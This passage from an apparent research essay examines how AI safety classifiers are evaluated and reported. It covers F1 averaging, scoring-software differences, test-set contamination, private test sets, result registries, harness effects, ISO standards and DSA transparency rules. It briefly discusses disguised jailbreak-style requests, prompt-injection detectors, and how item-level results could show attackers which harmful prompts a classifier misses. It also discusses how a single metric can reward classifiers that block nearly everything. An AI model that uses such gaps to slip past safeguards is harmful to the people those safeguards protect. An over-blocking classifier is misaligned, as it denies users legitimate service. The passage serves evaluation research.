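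Recall at a 1% FPR is likely to be unstable too, because it depends on a few high-scoring safe items. But a more stable metric may not measure what the operator needs, since even a metric that gave every classifier the same score would be perfectly stable.

### Which scores it makes sense to average

*Some Common Mistakes in IR Evaluation, and How They Can Be Avoided* (Fuhr, 2017) lists ten practices that researchers should give up. Few people would defend some of them, such as forming hypotheses after seeing the results or running many significance tests without correction. More controversially, Fuhr argued that researchers shouldn't average reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant document comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. His reason was that equal differences in the score don't represent equal differences in quality. Moving the document from first to second place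 lowers the score by 0.5, as much as moving it from second place out of the list.

Which system scores better can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose system A ranks the relevant document first for one query and fourth for another, while system B ranks it second for both. System A has the better mean reciprocal rank (0.625 against 0.5), but system B has the better mean rank (2 against 2.5).

Sakai (2020) replied in *On Fuhr's Guideline for IR Evaluation* that these recommendations are not all absolute truths, and that conference chairs and journal editors should be careful about imposing them. There is a good case for averaging reciprocal ranks if they measure how much users value each position. If a user loses half the benefit when the answer comes second, equal differences in the score are equal differences in benefit. Answering Fuhr's objection then requires evidence about users.

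The same issue affects averages of F1 in guardrail papers. If precision and recall are equal, a fall in F1 from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles a classifier's errors, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.50 adds only about 11%. A plain mean treats the two falls as equal. The Spam track's lam% averages log-odds instead, so doubling a small error rate counts roughly the same wherever it occurs, and this can change how filters rank. One filter, Bogofilter, had error rates of 0.09% and 10.86%, and another, 621SPAM1, had 2.20% and 1.23%. 621SPAM1 is much better by the plain mean (1.7% against 5.5%), but Bogofilter is better by lam% (1.02% against 1.65%). Choosing between the two averages requires a judgment about how harmful each error is.

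### One name, several programs

Software libraries can calculate metrics with the same name differently. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev, 2021) compared libraries for evaluating recommender systems and found that, given the same input, they returned different results for metrics with the same name. Precision was the only metric that all the libraries and papers defined in the same way. In 47% of the cases examined in papers, the definition was missing or unclear.

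Using a single program such as trec_eval removes most of these differences, but scores can still depend on its version and settings. NIST's notes for version 8.1 describe a bug in the bpref metric that affected versions 6 to 7.3. The developers fixed it in version 8.0, changed the major version number because the results were no longer compatible, and kept the faulty formula as "old_bpref" so users could still reproduce earlier scores.

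By default, trec_eval also skips any topic for which a system returned nothing. If a system answers 40 of 50 topics and averages 0.30 on those 40, its score is 0.30 by default, but 0.24 with the option that counts missing topics as zero. Anyone writing code to score safety classifiers has to make the same choice about malformed answers and refusals.

A later Python package, ir-measures, separates the definition of a metric from the code that calculates it. A researcher writes the metric in a standard notation, including details such as the cut-off and the lowest grade that counts as relevant, and the package passes the calculation to an existing program such as trec_eval. This makes the settings visible, though two programs could still give different scores for the same notation.

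Machine translation researchers had a similar problem with BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human one. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between common configurations, mostly because researchers split the human translation into words in different ways. Post's program, sacreBLEU, does the splitting itself and prints each score with a short signature that records the program's version and settings such as how it treats capital letters and splits text into words.

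A signature takes little effort to add, and it lets a reader see at once whether two scores used the same formula. For a safety classifier, it would also have to record the dataset revision, the treatment of borderline labels, the threshold rule and the averaging method. Software that tags guardrail results attempts roughly this. A signature still wouldn't make results under different policies comparable.

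### Secret tests and public tests

The biggest obstacle to copying TREC is that most safety test sets have been public for years. According to *TREC 2007 Spam (and Email) Track Guidelines* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007), participants in the Spam track had to submit their filters before the organisers released the public test messages. The organisers ran the filters on the private messages themselves, so developers could not have trained on either set.

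Developers of new safety classifiers have no such barrier. A classifier's underlying language model may have learned from web pages that contain the test prompts, and developers may have fine-tuned it on the same prompts or close variants. A shared scoring program would still calculate F1 correctly, but the score would overstate how well the classifier handles new prompts. Young found that Qwen3Guard-8B was much less accurate on new prompts than on public ones, which fits this explanation, although the new prompts may also have been harder.

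Private test sets would help, and the Spam track gives some evidence that they can be used alongside public ones. In a preliminary analysis, results on Cormack and Lynam's public collection differed from those on the private mailboxes no more than the private results differed from one another. They had expected the public collection to give odd results because they had built it by inserting recent spam into old Enron email.

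The same procedure would work for classifiers with downloadable weights, which an organiser can run without revealing any prompts. Commercial services are harder, because the organiser would have to send the test prompts to the company running the service, which could keep them. Private prompts also prevent outsiders from checking the labels, so the organisers would need to publish their labelling policy and replace the prompts regularly. After each replacement, older classifiers would have to run on the new prompts before their scores could be compared with those of newer classifiers.

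## Attempts at common reporting for safety classifiers

Safety classifiers have no equivalent of TREC, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* states that there is still no common standard for evaluating them. Several groups have produced parts of one, including shared test software, a registry of results, and general rules for reporting classifier performance.

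### Shared test software

GuardBench, by Bassani and Sanchez, is both a benchmark and a Python library. In the current version, a developer writes one function that takes conversations and returns the probability that each is unsafe. The library downloads the 40 datasets, converts them to one format, runs the function and saves the results. The datasets have different categories of harm, so Bassani and Sanchez reduced all the labels to safe or unsafe. All users therefore get the same label mapping and F1 formula.

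The public GuardBench leaderboard shows much less than the library saves. It gives the F1 of 15 classifiers on six merged test sets and each classifier's unweighted mean. Five of the six sets contain the same prompts in different languages, so the mean largely measures how well a classifier handles those prompts across languages. MD-Judge ranks 11th on the mean but would rank fifth on the two English sets alone.

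About 61% of the prompts are unsafe, so a program that flags every prompt would have an F1 of about 76. Six of the 15 classifiers score lower than that on the German prompts. ShieldGemma-2B, whose scores published elsewhere contradict each other, has an F1 of 77.2 on the English prompts. Without its recall or FPR, readers can't tell whether it separates safe prompts from unsafe ones or flags most of both.

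IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's best models scored 86% and 85% across GuardBench's 40 datasets. But those figures are the leaderboard's means, and the leaderboard's six sets leave out GuardBench's six datasets of longer conversations. The article also describes GuardBench as a test of detecting jailbreak attempts, although Bassani and Sanchez deliberately excluded such attempts from it.

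Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published its own test in 2026 in partnership with NVIDIA. It used 7,232 prompts: all 450 from XSTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 1,699 from WildGuardTest. The headline score is the unweighted mean of the three F1 scores, but the company also shows recall and specificity for each set. XSTest's class sizes are public, so readers can convert its recall and specificity into confusion counts. The comparison includes NVIDIA's own classifiers, although Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

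The company also published the instructions it gave each model. It gave ShieldGemma-9B a single broad guideline, whereas Google ran the model once for each type of harm and took the highest score. The two procedures may give different results, but readers can see that they differ.

*guard-eval-harness*, a program from the security company Virtue Research, keeps the most detail. It has more than 80 built-in test sets, and each run saves a folder with the exact settings, a description of each dataset, the metrics and the classifier's prediction for every item. These folders resemble TREC's archived runs, but nobody collects the folders, so they help other researchers only if the person who ran the test publishes them.

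### A registry with a rule for comparisons

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is software for running many classifiers through one interface. Its documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, describes a registry in which two scores count as comparable only if they have the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and harness. The software never puts scores that aren't comparable in the same column, so it keeps an F1 at the optimal threshold separate from an F1 at a threshold of 0.5. A missing score appears as a dash, not as zero.

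| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guardrail | deepset (a detector of prompt injection) |
| Value | 0.91 |
| Metric | F1 |
| Threshold policy | fixed at 0.5 |
| Test set | deepset-prompt-injections |
| Revision of the test set | "test" |
| Label mapping | injections are the positives |
| Harness | published, from the model card |
| Contamination | yes, because deepset trained on this dataset |

The real entries are less complete. The table compares the entries for WildGuard (Han et al.) and Llama Guard 3, a successor to the model by Inan et al.

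| Test set | Metric | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | F1 | 0.816 | 0.841 |
| WildGuardMix | F1 | 0.956 (marked as contaminated) | 0.830 |
| Aegis | F1 | 0.861 | 0.765 |
| JailbreakBench | F1 | 0.811 | 0.891 |
| XSTest | FPR | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench (harmless prompts that look harmful) | FPR | 78.9% | 12.6% |

Every entry lists the dataset revision as "unspecified". The rule only checks that the entries are equal, so two unspecified revisions would count as a match even if the data differed. The tables have no column for the label mapping, and the page on Llama Guard 3 doesn't state which of the model's two sizes produced the scores.

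The scores also seem to come from samples of the larger test sets. On the full WildGuardTest, the denominator of F1 (2TP + FP + FN) would normally be well over 1,000. But all eight F1 scores in the table match fractions with denominators below 300 to the registry's six decimal places. WildGuard's 0.955932, for example, matches 282/295. Such matches would be unlikely if Mozilla.ai had used the large sets in full. The record has no field for the number of items or the share that are positive, and readers would need both before comparing these scores with those in other papers.

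JailbreakBench is small enough to use in full, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and only one set of counts fits each F1 score. WildGuard must have flagged 99 harmful prompts and 45 harmless ones, and Llama Guard 3 must have flagged 98 harmful prompts and 22 harmless ones. Reporting these four counts would have made the calculation unnecessary.

### One model scored by two harnesses

A test harness is the code that prompts a classifier, reads its output and computes the metric. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) measured how much the harness can matter in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, which presents a small classifier for Russian and English. They used one harness to compare the classifier with 34 others and another for internal tests. They warn that values from the two harnesses "are not interchangeable", even on the same items.

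| Items | Harness | Misses | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 945 responses, 61 harmful | comparison | 10 | 23 | 0.689 | 0.756 |
| 945 responses, 61 harmful | internal | 11 | 38 | 0.568 | 0.671 |
| 6,355 disguised requests, 2,756 harmful | comparison | 354 | 475 | 0.835 | 0.853 |
| 6,355 disguised requests, 2,756 harmful | internal | 339 | 500 | 0.829 | 0.852 |

The harnesses give different verdicts on at least 16 of the responses, which is under 2%, but F1 changes by 8.5 points because so few of the responses are harmful. On the disguised requests, which the team altered with misspellings, odd capitals and similar tricks, the extra false alarms and avoided misses almost cancel out, so the nearly equal F1 scores don't show that the harnesses gave the same verdicts on individual items.

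Oblakov and colleagues also use separate names for their F1 scores. "Harm-F1" is the score for the harmful class in the internal harness, and "combined-F1" is the score from the same formula in the comparison harness. The names are unusual, but they prevent readers from mixing up the two sets of results.

Each of these projects makes scores more consistent within its own tables, but scores from different projects can still conflict. WildGuard is a good test case because its weights are fixed.

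| Who ran WildGuard | F1, OpenAI Moderation | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 72.1 | 70.8 |
| Oblakov and colleagues | 72.7 | 43.5 |
| Mozilla.ai | 81.6 | – |

The first two report very similar scores on OpenAI Moderation, which suggests that both ran WildGuard in much the same way. Their 27-point gap on ToxicChat therefore probably comes from different items or labels. Leaving out the prompts that nobody annotated raised F1 by only about four points in the earlier example, so that alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

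### Standards and law

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (TS 4213, 2022) is a voluntary specification for classifiers of every kind. Evaluators must use the same test data for every model they compare, with no overlap with the training data. Developers must not use information from the test set to adjust a model's hyperparameters, the settings that govern how it learns. Tuning a decision threshold on the test data causes the same over-optimism that this rule is meant to prevent, though it is debatable whether a threshold is a hyperparameter.

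TS 4213 covers F1, class averages, AUPRC and McNemar's test, and lets the choice of metric depend on the use case. It also recommends measuring how well annotators agree. Its clause on reporting fits on the last of the main text's 21 pages. ISO and IEC plan to replace the specification with *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, a full international standard with a wider scope. They registered the draft on 29 May 2026, and it is in the enquiry phase, when national members comment and vote.

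According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services that moderate their users' content to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The duty does not apply to developers of classifiers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out templates for these reports, with a section on automated moderation and "indicators of accuracy". The templates have applied since 1 July 2025. Before then, services reported in inconsistent ways that were hard to compare, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025).

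Platforms have published the first reports in the common machine-readable format, according to CADE's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data*. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* lists what the reports must contain, including the share of decisions made with full or partial automation, accuracy indicators, and the number of complaints that led a platform to reverse its decision. But the European Commission's example of what readers can now compare is the volume of decisions about subjects such as scams and the protection of minors, which doesn't show how often those decisions were right.

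Platforms can also calculate accuracy differently under a common heading. Suppose a platform's software removes 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly, and users appeal 50 removals and win 40. The platform could report an error rate of 4%, by dividing successful appeals by removals, or 80%, by dividing them by all appeals. The true share of wrong removals is 20%. None of these figures accounts for harmful posts the software missed.

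DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* says that independent experts advised Facebook in 2019 to publish precision and recall, and not to rely on appeals as its only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such metrics, although it already used them internally. HIIG, a German research institute, published an analysis of reports that seven very large platforms issued in 2024. It argues that the new template can fix only some of the reports' faults.

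### A minimal record

Solanke recommends that every benchmark release include a registry of exact metric definitions. A similar record for each published classifier test could be short. The registry's five conditions cover most of how a score was produced, and the STARD checklist adds the counts and intervals that readers need to reuse the score. The table shows such a record for HiveTraceGuard-Pro on its developers' main Russian test, run with the internal harness.

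| Field | HiveTraceGuard-Pro on robustness-test |
|---|---|
| Data, revision and size | 11,879 requests and responses; revision **missing**; data private |
| Prevalence | 3,162 harmful items, or 26.6% |
| Label mapping | harmful = positive; many harmful items have a harmless counterpart on the same topic |
| Harness and input format | internal code, **withheld**; replies entered as if a user had written them |
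| Score rule | compares the model's logits for "safe" and "unsafe" |
| Threshold and where chosen | 0.5, fixed by the rule |
| Items without a verdict | none, since the rule always picks one of two answers |
| Confusion counts | TP 2,798, FN 364, FP 607, TN 8,110 |
| Recall at stated FPRs | **missing** from the main results, which give a ROC-AUC of 0.973 |
| Intervals | **missing** for the whole test |
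| Use in development | the team used this test to accept or reject changes |
| Item-level outputs | **withheld** |

The entry for items without a verdict matters more in the comparison of 35 classifiers, because Oblakov and colleagues graded each classifier only on items for which it gave a usable verdict. Three classifiers flagged every safe prompt on the XSafety test, yet they scored 96.0, 71.7 and 56.2. If they also flagged nearly every harmful prompt, they must have been graded on quite different items to get such different scores.

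One set of counts for the whole test is still not enough, because the test's three parts differ. The paper gives enough detail to separate them.

| Part | TP | FN | FP | TN | Prevalence | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean requests | 331 | 14 | 69 | 4,165 | 7.5% | 95.9% | 1.6% | 0.889 |
| Disguised requests | 2,417 | 339 | 500 | 3,099 | 43.4% | 87.7% | 13.9% | 0.852 |
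| Responses | 50 | 11 | 38 | 846 | 6.5% | 82.0% | 4.3% | 0.671 |

The FPR is more than eight times as high on disguised requests as on clean ones, yet F1 is not much lower, mainly because harmful items are much more common among the disguised requests. If their prevalence were 7.5%, as it is among the clean requests, the same error rates would give an F1 of 0.49.

Readers can also calculate the missing intervals from the counts. The Wilson formula gives 87.3% to 89.6% for recall on the whole test and 6.4% to 7.5% for the FPR. But the interval for recall is too narrow, because nearly all the harmful requests are versions of 345 original prompts, each in its clean form and in eight disguised forms. If the classifier tended to get all nine versions right or all nine wrong, the correct interval could be almost three times as wide. Calculating it requires the classifier's verdict on each item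 and a code showing which items share an original.

### Objections to a common record

Some products, such as WildGuard and many commercial services, don't reveal scores, so an outsider can't measure their recall at a chosen FPR. The record can leave that field blank and still include confusion counts, which require only verdicts. Buyers could also infer from the blank that they couldn't adjust the threshold themselves.

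Common reporting is harder when test data are private. Oblakov and colleagues kept one set of Russian conversations untouched until their model was final. The model flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies in that set, an FPR of 56% (95% interval 45% to 67%), compared with 4.3% for the responses in the table above. A ban on private test sets would have discouraged this useful check. Developers can publish item-level scores without the text, although outsiders can't then check the labels.

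Item-level results could also help attackers if the prompts are public, because attackers could see which harmful prompts the classifier missed. This adds little risk for a model with public weights, since anyone can run the prompts and get the same results. The risk is greater for a commercial service, so publishing only the counts for each dataset may be better.

Reporting counts lets each service weigh misses and false alarms by its own priorities. This answers the objection that no single report can suit every service, although the objection is a good argument against a single compulsory metric. On JailbreakBench, WildGuard missed one harmful prompt and Llama Guard 3 missed two, but WildGuard raised 23 more false alarms. WildGuard is the better choice only for a service that considers one miss worse than 23 false alarms. If only 1% of prompts were harmful and the error rates stayed the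 same, one miss would have to be worse than about 2,300 false alarms. Readers can't do either calculation from the F1 scores, 0.811 for WildGuard and 0.891 for Llama Guard 3, without first recovering the counts.

A common standard could also lock researchers into a poor metric. On XSafety, the three highest scores among the 35 classifiers belong to models that flagged at least 97.5% of the safe prompts. If that score alone were the standard, developers would have a reason to build classifiers that block almost everything. A record that also includes the FPR makes this problem obvious, but it can't prevent developers from inflating scores by training on the test data. HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 99.9% of the attacks in a Russian set of prompt injections, but at least 27.1% of that set overlaps with its training data. Oblakov and colleagues disclosed the overlap, but a developer who wanted to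 hide it could leave the field blank or fill it in falsely.

Authors who publish counts and outputs can still promote a metric of their own. Oblakov and colleagues rank the classifiers by the geometric mean of 19 group scores, which puts their model third of 35. They also report that it ranks fifth without three of the groups, which are their own private test sets. With counts for every group, readers could also try other weights or formulas.

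Some custom metrics can't be calculated from the basic record alone. The Policy Shift Score for image classifiers requires a code that shows which items form a pair, and measuring whether a guardrail intervenes before an agent does harm requires the time of each alarm. Researchers who introduce such a metric would have to publish those fields too.
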